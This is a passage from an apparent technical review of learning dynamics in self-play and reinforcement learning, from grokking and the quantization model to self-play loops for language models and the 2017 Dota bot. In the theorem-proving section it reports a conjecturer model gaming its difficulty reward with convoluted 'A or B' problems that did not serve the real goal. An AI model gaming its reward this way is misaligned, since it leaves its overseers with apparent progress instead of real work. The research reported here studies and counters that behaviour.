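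The researchers tracked rewards and the movement of objects instead of a rating, so the experiment doesn't show that overall strength rose smoothly. One team's reward is the other's loss, so both curves can go up and down while both teams improve. After the hiders learned to lock all the boxes, their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have enough time to lock everything. A new skill can therefore be obvious to someone watching the games without causing a sudden rise in the reward.

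The new strategies weren't signs of broad progress either. Baker and colleagues tested agents from different stages of hide-and-seek training on five other tasks in the same simulated world. Later agents did better on navigation tasks that required memory, but performance on construction tasks was unrelated to how far the agents had progressed through the strategies.

### When language models fail for hundreds of steps

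Some language models improve even more suddenly. They almost never succeed for hundreds of training steps, and then their success rate rises rapidly. The experiments in this part use problems that researchers chose, so they aren't self-play. But the models get rewards for answers that pass an automatic check, much as Zhao and colleagues' solver does.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a browser game about sorting robots by the colours on their tapes. The model had to write a small program in a notation the researchers invented, so it couldn't have seen solutions during its earlier training. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program had to recognise tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The starting model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved none of the test puzzles even with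 128 attempts at each.

Rewarding only programs that passed every test didn't work, because the training method learns from differences between attempts and every attempt received zero reward. Giving partial credit for each test passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The researchers then started with partial credit and switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before suddenly rising to nearly 100%.

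Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", meaning a long period without visible progress followed by abrupt improvement. They report the same pattern with other models and other kinds of problem. Repeating the training run with several random seeds would show how much the length of that period depends on chance.

All-or-nothing scores can make smooth progress look like a jump, but here the reward used in training was all-or-nothing too. A simple model shows how such a reward can produce a real burst of learning. Suppose that training adjusts a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of success, always in the direction that raises the average reward. The success rate p then rises at the speed

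k × p² × (1 − p)²

where k is a constant. The factor p × (1 − p) appears twice because rare successes provide little to learn from, and because the same adjustment changes p by less when p is close to 0 or 1. With this formula, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 34 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. There is no moment of sudden insight in the equation, but a plot of p would look flat for a long time and then shoot up.

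Real training is more complicated, but successes are similarly scarce. Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts per training step, so a typical step would contain at most one correct program at a success rate of 0.1%, and about 77 at 10%.

The choice of problems can make the wait shorter or longer. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed tasks that require a chain of simple operations, with a reward only for the correct final result. Training mixes chains of different lengths, and the important quantity is the ratio between one length and the next:

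R = next length / current length

When R is small, the model begins to solve slightly longer problems while it is still learning from shorter ones, so it always has something useful to learn from and improves steadily. When R is large, the model masters the short problems long before it can solve any longer ones. Progress then almost stops, and a jump follows if the longer problems eventually become solvable.

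Huang and colleagues prove this for a highly simplified network that can already perform each single operation. Their experiments with multiplication showed a similar pattern. When the training problems included a gradual range of number lengths, the model progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones. With only a few widely separated lengths, success on the harder problems came late and suddenly, or not at all.

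A player facing a copy of itself wins about half of the decisive games, however weak it is, so it always has some successes to learn from. This may help explain why board-game programs start learning so quickly. But a specific manoeuvre such as box surfing can be extremely rare even when wins are common.

Confirming an apparent jump also takes several long runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes experiments with small language models that answer questions using a search tool. When only exact answers earned a reward, one run improved late in training. That run continued to step 310, but the curves for the other two seeds stop at steps 180 and 230, so they can't show whether the late rise was typical.

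Runs that start from the same model can have very different results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained models with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Starting from one model with 13.5% accuracy, four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the average across all eight was about 40%. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, so the gains probably came from abilities it already had. The large gains appeared abruptly as the researchers started runs from later checkpoints of the model's original training on text, which doesn't show that accuracy jumps within a single reinforcement-learning run.

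### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If a system learns thousands of skills suddenly but at different times, its overall progress can still be smooth. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea to explain why larger language models improve predictably. They assume that knowledge comes in small units, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not. They also assume that networks learn the most useful units first, and that how often the units are needed follows Zipf's law.

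Zipf's law is a pattern that appears, for example, in the frequencies of words. If items are in order from most to least common, the frequency of the item at rank k is proportional to

1 / k^s

where s is a constant, often close to 1 for words. In the quantization model, s must be greater than 1. After a network has learned the n most common skills, its remaining error comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

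remaining error ≈ A × n^(−(s − 1))

where A is a constant. The error therefore follows a power law, even though each skill arrives in a single step.

Suppose that s = 2, so the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. To keep the example simple, every task requires one skill, and the network fails whenever it hasn't learned that skill. If training time is inversely proportional to frequency and the first skill takes 1,000 steps, skill number k arrives after 1,000 × k² steps:

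| Training steps | Skills learned | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 39.2% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 24.0% |
| 25,000 | 5 | 11.0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 400,000 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 1,600,000 | 40 | 1.5% |

Learning the first skill removes 61% of the overall error at once, which would be obvious on any plot. When the twentieth skill is learned at 400,000 steps, a test of that skill alone jumps from complete failure to perfect success, but the overall error falls only from 3.1% to 3.0%. Late in training, each fourfold increase in steps roughly halves the overall error, so a researcher watching only that total would see a smooth power law and miss the jumps in individual skills.

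Michaud and colleagues tested their idea on an artificial task made up of 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed Zipf's law, so some appeared much more often than others. The error on each puzzle stayed high for a while and then fell quickly, at different times for different puzzles, while the average error fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work, though the researchers designed the task to fit their assumptions.

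The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues looked at how well models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. For some tokens the error dropped at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on many skills at once, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume the learning itself is gradual. They had no repeated runs with different seeds at each size, so some of the sharp drops could also be noise.

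Later work supports some parts of the quantization model better than others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of small tasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many of these tasks gradually and at the same time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) says that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the model to derive a formula for how network size and the amount of unique text jointly limit what a network learns.

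### Do AlphaZero's positions fit the model?

Neumann and Gros tested the idea on self-play, using board positions as a rough substitute for skills. They counted how often each position appeared in games played by AlphaZero agents and found that the frequencies followed Zipf's law, with exponents between 0.75 and 1.05 in the four games they studied.

A game's branching alone can produce this pattern. Suppose players choose at random among seven moves each turn and no two sequences lead to the same position. After one move, seven positions are possible, and each appears in a seventh of the games. After two moves, 49 are possible, and each appears in one game out of 49. Every extra move multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the frequency of each by seven, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. In real games, the rules and the players' preferences smooth out the steps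 between these groups of equally common positions.

AlphaZero also learned common positions better than rare ones, as the quantization model predicts. In Connect Four, the network's estimates of the result were less accurate for rarer positions, even though these were easier for a conventional solver to evaluate. Common positions occur mostly near the start of the game, where there are more possible continuations, and the solver needed much longer to evaluate them.

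But the error rose smoothly with rank for networks of all sizes, while the simplest version of the model predicts a sharp jump. For example, if a network had fully learned the 10,000 most common positions and nothing about the rest, its error would be low up to rank 10,000 and then jump. Neumann and Gros think the rise was smooth because positions are not independent skills, since learning about one position also helps with similar ones. Their result supports the order of learning that the quantization model predicts, but it can't show whether AlphaZero learns its underlying skills suddenly.

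Another difficulty is that the quantization model needs an exponent above 1 to produce a falling power law, but most of the exponents measured for board positions are below 1. The frequencies of the real skills may fall more steeply than those of positions, but nobody has identified the skills well enough to check.

Neumann and Gros also varied the randomness in how the trained agents chose moves. Less randomness made some positions much more common and also changed the relationship between network size and playing strength. The effect appeared even in a range where the agents' chance of choosing the best move stayed the same, which suggests that the mix of positions matters. But the exponent for position frequency and the exponent for playing strength didn't change in proportion to each other, as the quantization model predicts they should.

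### When larger networks play worse

Learning more skills doesn't always make a stronger player. Neumann and Gros found that playing strength in Oware and Checkers rose steadily with network size, then fell abruptly among larger networks.

The cause may be how these games end. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so the game can end in a huge number of positions. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces, and many games end in one of a small number of nearly empty positions, so these endgames appear very often in the training data. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two opposing kings on a Checkers board. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but from about the 164th most common position onwards, more than 80% are from late in the game.

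At that point the error of most Oware networks rises sharply, by up to a factor of ten. The largest networks avoid this because they have learned the endgames well, but they judge openings worse than smaller networks do. The loss outweighs the gain, because a simple search can usually find the best move in an endgame with few options, while good judgement in the opening is much harder to replace.

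Measurements during training suggest that the largest Oware network forgot some of what it had learned. Its error on openings fell, levelled off and eventually rose, while its error on endgames kept falling. Neumann and Gros propose that this happens because the correct evaluation of an opening changes as both sides get stronger. The same position can start to lead to different results, so the network has to keep relearning it. The result of a late endgame depends much less on the players' skill, so what the network has learned about it stays correct.

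A small network can store little about endgames, so it would mostly relearn the common openings. A large network could keep its average error low by memorizing many endgames, even if what it had learned about openings was out of date. Earlier research also found that changing targets can leave parts of a network inactive, which might make relearning harder.

Neumann and Gros present this explanation as a hypothesis. Removing all the late positions from training doesn't solve the problem in Oware, so the harmful skills can't simply be equated with late positions. Their analysis also leaves out positions that appeared only once, which make up most of the distinct positions the agents encountered. In Checkers, the change from openings to endgames is more gradual, which makes the link to declining strength harder to see.

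The reversal is a serious exception to the quantization model, in which a larger network keeps the common skills and adds rarer ones. But it comes from comparing separately trained networks of different sizes, so it doesn't show that any one player suddenly became weaker during training.

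## Do language models keep improving on tasks they set themselves?

Language models usually gain most in the first round or two of self-play. In many published runs, the gains nearly stop within three to six rounds, although one 200-round run kept improving for much longer. It is often unclear whether a short run reached a real limit or was held back by something in its set-up.

The possible limits depend on where the reward comes from. Some methods compare the model's answers with existing reference answers. In others, such as Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero, the model writes its own tasks, and the reward comes from a program that checks the answers or from how well the model's answers agree with each other. Another method, SPIRAL, trains copies of a model against each other in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The win rate between equal copies stays near 50%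 however good they become, so researchers need outside tests to see progress.

### How the loops work

The best-known method with reference answers is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), from 2024. In each iteration, the model answers a large set of prompts. Training then tries to raise the quantity

β log(π(y|x) / πk(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x) / πk(y′|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is its reference answer and y′ is the model's own answer. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, πk is the probability it assigned at the start of the iteration, and β is a constant. The quantity grows when the model makes the reference answer more likely and its own earlier answer less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, which should be closer to the references.

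*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIF, a version of SPIN that limits how large the reward can get. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) adapts SPIN to spreadsheet formulas. The original SPIN treats every answer other than the reference as a mistake, so it would penalise A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 when the reference is SUM(A1:A5). FormulaSPIN runs both formulas. If a different formula produces the right result, its penalty is at most a quarter of the penalty for a wrong one.

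*π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write their own questions and answer them with a search engine. One copy of the model, the examiner, searches for facts and turns them into a question with a known answer, which a second copy, the student, tries to answer. As with the proposer in Absolute Zero, the examiner's reward for difficulty is highest for questions the student can barely answer. A third copy, the teacher, is given the steps the examiner used to build the question and guides the student token by token. An earlier method, Dr. Zero, is similar but has no teacher.

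In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) taught models to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service. A generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call, and a solver has to produce the call. The generator gets the full reward for difficulty if the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of eight attempts, and the reward falls smoothly outside that range. The two roles start from the same model but have separate parameters.

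### What happens in the first few iterations

The table gives results for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the number before the B). The SPIF rows average four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense over five seeds, and the FormulaSPIN rows come from one test over three seeds. The π-Play and Dr. Zero rows average seven question-answering tests, all run by Zhang and colleagues.

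| Method | Model | Measure | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIF | Qwen3-4B | Correct answers | 63.2% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% | |
| SPIF | Qwen3-14B | Correct answers | 72.9% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.0% | |
| FormulaSPIN | Llama-3.1-8B | Formula identical to reference | 68.2% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| FormulaSPIN | Llama-3.1-8B | Formula gives right result | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.7% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
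| Dr. Zero | Qwen3-8B | Correct answers | 21.3% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% | |
| π-Play | Qwen3-4B | Correct answers | 9.8% | 35.5% | 35.7% | 35.7% | |
| π-Play | Qwen3-8B | Correct answers | 21.3% | 36.4% | 39.0% | 40.0% | |

Improvement slows in every row, but not always for the same reason. FormulaSPIN's gains in correct results were 1.4, 2.2, 2.2 and then 0.2 points. In that last iteration, Xie cut the learning rate to a fifth and raised the constant β from 0.1 to 5, which keeps the new model closer to the old one. Either change could slow learning. Xie instead suggests that the generated formulas were approaching the limit of the model's ability, but the available evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

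Xie also tested the model on Sheetpedia, a set of 2,167 formulas from real spreadsheets. The share of exact matches rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four iterations, then was 68.9% and 69.2% in the next two. Those last two changes were only about five formulas each, so the curve was flat after the fourth iteration. But if Xie kept the lower learning rate for the last two iterations, the cause of the plateau is still uncertain.

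Li and colleagues ran SPIF with the same settings in every iteration, so a change of settings can't explain why its average score levelled off after the third of six iterations with Qwen3-4B. The original SPIN did worse in their tests. After three iterations with the same model it averaged 64.8%, about the same as ordinary supervised training on the same reference answers (64.9%).

π-Play's smaller model seems to have stopped learning after one iteration, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as starting to plateau. The average hides a disagreement between the tests. In the third iteration, the score on a test called Bamboogle fell from 35.2% to 28.8%, while the average of the other six rose by a full point. Bamboogle's scores all move in steps of 0.8 points, as they would on a test of 125 questions, so the fall amounts to eight questions. The apparent stop could easily be noise from the smallest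 test.

π-Play's huge first gain also needs some caution. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B scored 9.8%, while a version of the same model trained to follow instructions scored 23.8%. Part of the first gain may therefore come from learning to use the search tool and answer in the expected form.

Acikgoz and colleagues trained Tool-R0 for five iterations of 50 steps each. Their 0.5B and 1.5B models peaked around the third iteration and then stayed level or got slightly worse, while their 3B model was still improving at the end. They suggest that larger models take longer to reach their limit. π-Play fits this, since its 8B model kept improving when its 4B model stalled. But Tool-R0's 3B model improved much less per iteration than its 1.5B model. Over the first three iterations, the 3B model's average on five tests rose from 44.0% to 48.5%, while the 1.5B model's rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. Such a small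 gain by the 3B model is hard to tell from a plateau.

The shape of a curve is also hard to identify from so few points. π-Play's 8B model scored 36.4%, 39.0% and 40.0% over three iterations. An exponential curve that levels off at 40.6% fits these scores exactly, but such a curve can fit any three points with shrinking gains. A logarithmic curve through the first two points misses the third by less than one point, and it has no upper limit. Telling the two apart would require more iterations. By the sixth, the exponential curve would still be at 40.6%, while the logarithmic curve would have passed 43%.

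### Why the gains run out

Methods that imitate reference answers have a limit built into them. Once the model's answers look just like the references, training can no longer raise one without raising the other. Li and colleagues derive how quickly SPIN can get there:

D(k) ≤ (1 − 1/β)^k × D(0)

D(k) is the KL divergence between the model and the reference answers after k iterations, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. If β is 2, this distance at least halves in each iteration. This is exponential convergence to the reference data.

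The derivation requires β to be at least 1 and each iteration to find the best possible solution. Xie's first three iterations used a β of 0.1, so the formula doesn't cover them. The formula explains why a ceiling exists, but we can't use it to predict when a real run will reach that ceiling. Test scores also don't have to follow the KL divergence, since a model can closely match the style of the references and still get answers wrong.

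The ceiling set by the reference formulas may not be very high either. When Xie checked 500 reference formulas by hand, about 18% had a shorter or more natural alternative. The model also has less to learn from each new batch as it improves, because FormulaSPIN skips any generated formula that exactly matches its reference. The share of such matches rose from 71.4% to 76.1% over the four iterations.

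A model that writes its own tasks doesn't have this ceiling, but it can run out of useful tasks. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict their output, much as in Absolute Zero. In their best run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the model was adding new problems, rose more slowly until step 440 as it reused old ones, and then stopped rising. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the tasks the model proposed entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues blame the requirement that tasks match the model's current ability. Admitting some invalid programs did not help.

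π-Play's slowdown doesn't seem to come from tasks becoming too easy, another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues saved 2,000 questions from each iteration and tested the student from the end of the first iteration on all of them. It answered 57.1% of the questions from the first iteration, 51.9% from the second and 45.1% from the third. The examiner was still making the questions harder when the student's gains on outside tests had become small. The student was also still learning, since after the second iteration it answered 53.3% of the third set, up from 45.1%. Some of that progress apparently didn't carry over to the outside tests.

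Acikgoz and colleagues tested what the generator contributes by changing one part of Tool-R0 at a time. With the 1.5B model, the full method averaged 47.8%. The average fell to 43.5% without the reward for difficulty, 41.7% without any training for the generator, and 30.4% when both roles used the same parameters. They think the two roles pulled the shared parameters in conflicting directions. Such a conflict can't be a general rule, because Zhao and colleagues and Pu and colleagues each trained a single model in both roles and still saw large gains. Inventing a realistic request with a list of tools may have less in common with solving it than writing a program has with predicting its output.

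A different explanation is that a model can learn from itself only while it is better at recognising good answers than at giving them. This difference in ability, called the solver-verifier gap, leads to a specific prediction about the shape of the improvement curve.

### When performance collapses

Some runs get worse instead of levelling off. Xie found that the original SPIN's performance on spreadsheet formulas began to decline after the first iteration. The same formula could be the reference answer in one example and the mistake in another, so training pushed the model both towards it and away from it.

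Pu and colleagues studied much more severe failures, in which accuracy fell almost to zero. They argue that preventing such failures depends more on the rule for admitting new tasks to the training pool than on the rewards, which other researchers had mostly tried to improve. Their strict filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times.

They compared this filter with no filter at all, using two kinds of reward. One reward checked answers against the program's true output. The other only measured agreement among the model's 16 answers to the same question, so an answer shared by k of them earned k/16. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language of their own, in which every valid program has exactly one whole number as its output. Four of the seven combinations they tried show the pattern:

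| Filter | Reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | True output | 71% | 61% |
| Strict | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| None | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| None | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language. With the strict filter, it learned under both rewards, and its Python score was only four points lower when agreement was rewarded. Without the filter, it failed in Python under both rewards.

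A reward for agreement can fail because a popular wrong answer earns more than a rare right one. If 12 of the 16 answers share the same mistake and four are right, each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each right one 0.25, so training makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns 1, and the model has no differences in reward to learn from. In Python without the filter, the model reached almost complete agreement on wrong answers within about 200 steps. This happened even faster when the proposer's reward used the true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the answers to converge.

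Checking against the true output failed for another reason. Without the filter, the model wrote programs whose output could vary, for example because it depended on the order in which Python stored a set. The "true" output then gave the solver very little information. Such programs can't exist in the tiny language, where the runs with true outputs stayed close to their starting level. The paper's claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for Python but is too strong for the tiny language, at least with regard to collapse. Absolute Zero already discards programs that fail, so these results are better evidence for keeping such a filter than for expecting Absolute Zero to collapse.

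Pu and colleagues then let through a fixed share of the invalid programs, using agreement as the reward. Python accuracy late in training was 67.4% with no invalid programs let through, 66.8% with 5%, 65.1% with 20% and 0.4% with 40%. This very steep drop is between runs with different settings, so it doesn't show a jump during any one run. It also depends on the test. In the 40% run, the average over a broader mix of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%.

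Accuracy did fall suddenly during one run, which used the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the invalid programs. Until step 400 it kept pace with the run that stayed strict, but by step 450 its accuracy was down to 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict run. This could mean damage builds up unseen for hundreds of steps. But the run that admitted 5% from the start ended at 66.8%, which is hard to explain if admitting the same share later does so much harm. Pu and colleagues don't report repeated runs with other seeds, so the fall may be partly chance.

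*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) names two risks in training a model on tasks it sets itself: the proposer may write invalid or uninformative problems, and the solver may become too specialised in a narrow range of them. Checking that a program runs filters out invalid problems, but not uninformative ones.

### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Tasks that were valid but useless were the main obstacle in the longest of these experiments. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to get DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes mathematical proofs, to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems. The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In each round, one copy of the model, the solver, tried every target eight times. For each target still unsolved, a second copy, the conjecturer, wrote an easier, related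 problem for the solver to practise on.

Most earlier methods rewarded the conjecturer only for problems of the right difficulty. Bailey and colleagues found that over a long run it learned to exploit this by writing long, convoluted statements. Without further control, more than 80% of its problems ended in a conclusion of the form "A or B". These were difficult enough to earn a reward but did not help with the targets. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy, the guide, which scores each problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward became

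reward = (1 − solve rate) × guide score

with zero for problems the solver never solved and for the easiest 30% of each batch. The guide's parameters stayed fixed during self-play, so it could not drift along with the conjecturer.

With the guide, self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated limit of the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method tested. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the targets than a version with 671 billion parameters could solve in four attempts. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on these problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each. The main measure also counts a problem as solved after a single success, so it can't fall even if the model later loses the ability to prove it. However, the share of targets that the model solved within eight fresh attempts also rose steadily, so repeated luck can't explain the improvement.

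The experiment is good evidence that some of the early plateaus in self-play are avoidable. But the system had some human help. Before the main experiment, the researchers did a long test run, read the problems it generated, and told the guide which flaws to mark down. Without those instructions, the guide might have let the conjecturer drift into generating some other kind of useless problem.

The solver was a weak point too. When it was trained with a method called CISPO, its attempts at a problem became too similar. Nearly identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves few problems of medium difficulty for the conjecturer to earn rewards from. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the conjecturer, the solver soon learned what it could from the available problems, and its progress slowed. Long runs seem to need both the solver and the conjecturer to keep changing,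 which may be why such runs are rare.

The model either proves a theorem or doesn't, so success looks sudden, but some gradual improvement apparently came first. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that the model solved. As the first proof of a target approached, the practice problems for it were more and more often at a suitable level for training.

### Do the curves have a ceiling?

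Bailey and colleagues estimated the limit of each method by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the number of answers the model has generated, which stands in for compute. R0 is the starting level, A is the limit, Cmid is the value of C at which the model is halfway from R0 to A, and B controls how steep the rise is. The form of the curve comes from earlier work, including that of Khatri and colleagues (2025), who used it for ordinary reinforcement learning on language models.

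The curve is a sigmoid only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, it is steepest at the start if B is 1 or less. It also approaches its limit more slowly than an exponential curve would. With B = 1, tripling the compute late in training cuts the remaining gap to about a third, and making the same proportional cut again takes three times as much additional compute.

The estimated limit was 7% higher with self-play than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving out a random half of the data changed the estimates by only about 1.1%, and they were also stable without the last 10%, 20% or 30% of training. The difference between the methods is therefore probably real. But these checks assume that the curve has the right form, and fitting a formula that includes a limit will always produce an estimate of that limit, even if none exists.

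*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried two forms on ordinary reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B, which practised on mathematics or on mathematics and code. One was a sigmoid like the one above, and the other was a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which never levels off. Both fitted the observed part of training well. A made-up example shows how this can happen. The sigmoid here starts at 40%, has a limit of 80% and uses B = 1 and a midpoint of one million answers, while the line gains ten points each time compute triples:

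| Answers generated | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 333,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 60% | 60% |
| 3 million | 70% | 70% |
| 9 million | 76% | 80% |
| 27 million | 79% | 90% |

The straight line and the sigmoid are practically the same over the first ninefold increase in compute. Only a much longer run would separate them, and by then the straight line would be close to 100%, the maximum score. Scores must level off eventually, so the useful question is whether they do so at the level the sigmoid predicts.

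A good fit on one set of tasks may also be a poor guide to another. According to Bailey and colleagues, Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO reached a higher limit than competing methods. But when Bailey and colleagues compared three methods without self-play on the theorem-proving targets, CISPO did worst because its answers lost their variety. The limit of a fitted curve therefore depends on the model, tasks and training method. Bailey and colleagues raised it by changing how the model chose its practice problems, while keeping the same 7B model and targets.

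## Can a self-play loop improve exponentially?

Most of these language models improved more slowly after a few rounds, but there is a simple argument that self-play should speed up. A better player plays better games, so the next version can learn more from them than the last version could from earlier games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) says that a system trained on a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas in self-play the training data improves along with the player. If the speed of learning rises in proportion to skill, skill grows exponentially.

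### The 2017 Dota bot

Supporters of this argument cite the bot that OpenAI described in that post, a predecessor of OpenAI Five that played Dota 2 one against one. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), it learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating human games or using tree search. When OpenAI plotted the TrueSkill rating of its best bot over time, the line was nearly straight, "meaning the team improved the bot exponentially over time". A straight line does mean exponential improvement here, because TrueSkill is a logarithmic scale like Elo.

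OpenAI also listed the bot's results against humans. The ratings below are on Dota's own matchmaking scale, where 58% of players are below 3,000 and 99.99% are below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Human's rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 1,500 | The tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | 1,500 | The bot beats him |
| 30 June | 3,000 | The bot wins most games |
| 8 July | 7,500 | The bot barely gets its first win |
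| 7 August | 6,200, 8,500 and 8,900 | The bot wins 3–0, 2–1 and 3–0 |
| 9 August | 10,000 | The bot wins 10–0 |
| 10 August | 8,300 | The bot wins 6–0 |
| 11 August | 7,300 | The bot wins 2–0 |

The bot was improving fast. On 11 August it won 60% of its games against the previous day's version, a lead of about 70 Elo points, or 1.5 times the playing strength. But we can't confirm from the human results that the line was straight. A 10–0 win gives only a lower limit on the bot's lead, and the players' ratings are a rough guide to one-against-one play, since the world's top one-against-one player was the one rated 8,300.

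A bigger problem is that people were also improving the bot. OpenAI credits the gains to new input features, better algorithms and more computing power as well as to training. Its engineers also chose which combinations of items the bot could buy. When a professional beat the bot on 7 August by buying an unusual item early, they added his combination to the list. They trained the opening manoeuvre separately, without self-play, because it takes place before the opponent appears. Updating that part of the bot after the match on 9 August added one TrueSkill point, and further training before the next day's match added two.

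One episode shows self-play and engineering working together. Two days after the bot lost to an opponent with the unusual item, its newest version kept losing health in the first minutes of the game because it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking. Further self-play taught it to counter the trick. In the meantime, the engineers used the older bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, finishing this fix twenty minutes before their next opponent arrived.

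OpenAI was therefore accurate in writing that the *team* improved the bot exponentially. The chart records a project whose methods and computing power kept changing, so it can't show what the self-play loop would have done alone. The ratings also came from games between the bots, which can exaggerate improvement. Visitors at one event played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of trick that beat it.

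### An equation for the feedback

The verbal argument leaves out how strong the feedback has to be. A simple equation makes this explicit:

dS/dt = c × S^p

S is skill, t is training time with a constant supply of compute, and c is a positive constant. The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback. When skill rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about p%.

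If p is 1, the solution is exponential growth, S = S0 × e^(ct), where S0 is the starting skill. For any other p it is

S = (S0^(1−p) + (1−p) × c × t)^(1/(1−p))

Starting from S0 = 1 with c = 0.1, this gives:

| Feedback | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 20 | t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = −1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| p = 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 6 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 12 |
| p = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 148 |
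| p = 2 | 2 | 10 | – | – |

When p = 0, there is no feedback and skill rises in a straight line. When p is between 0 and 1, the gains get larger, but each doubling of skill takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite time, here t = 10. Real skill can't become infinite, so an equation with p above 1 must stop being valid before then.

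The argument that better players make better data supports only the claim that p is above 0. Exponential growth needs p to be exactly 1, or to stay very close to it. Better data raises p, but p falls if the remaining lessons are harder to find or learn. It is hard to tell from early results which effect is larger, because the rows for p = 0.5 and p = 1 are almost identical at t = 5.

Games have a best possible result, so the equation also needs a ceiling M:

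dS/dt = c × S^p × (1 − S/M)

The curve is a sigmoid when p = 1 and converges exponentially from the start when p = 0. With p = 2, a ceiling of 100 and the same starting values, skill almost jumps. It takes 9.2 units of time to rise from 1 to 10, then only 1.3 to rise from 10 to 90. Near the ceiling, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially whatever p is, so we can't tell from the slow end of a training run how strong the feedback was earlier.

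### What it would take to measure p

In principle, one can calculate p by comparing the speed of improvement at two levels of skill. If a player gains 10 units an hour at a skill of 100 and 14 units an hour at a skill of 200, then p is log(1.4)/log(2), or about 0.5. Exponential growth would require 20 units an hour at the higher level.

The answer depends on the scale used to measure skill, though. A player whose Elo rating rises in a straight line has p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 in playing strength. Replacing S with its square or square root moves p towards or away from 1 but never past it, whereas taking a logarithm can change p from 1 to 0, as in the Elo example. Researchers therefore need a scale on which "twice as skilled" means something before they ask whether p is above 1.

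Cost is one such scale. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines progress by how much cheaper it becomes to complete a fixed set of tasks equally well. For games, researchers could count how many search simulations a program needs to score 50% against a fixed outside opponent. If the program later needed half as many, its skill would have doubled on this scale, regardless of how the researchers calculated ratings.

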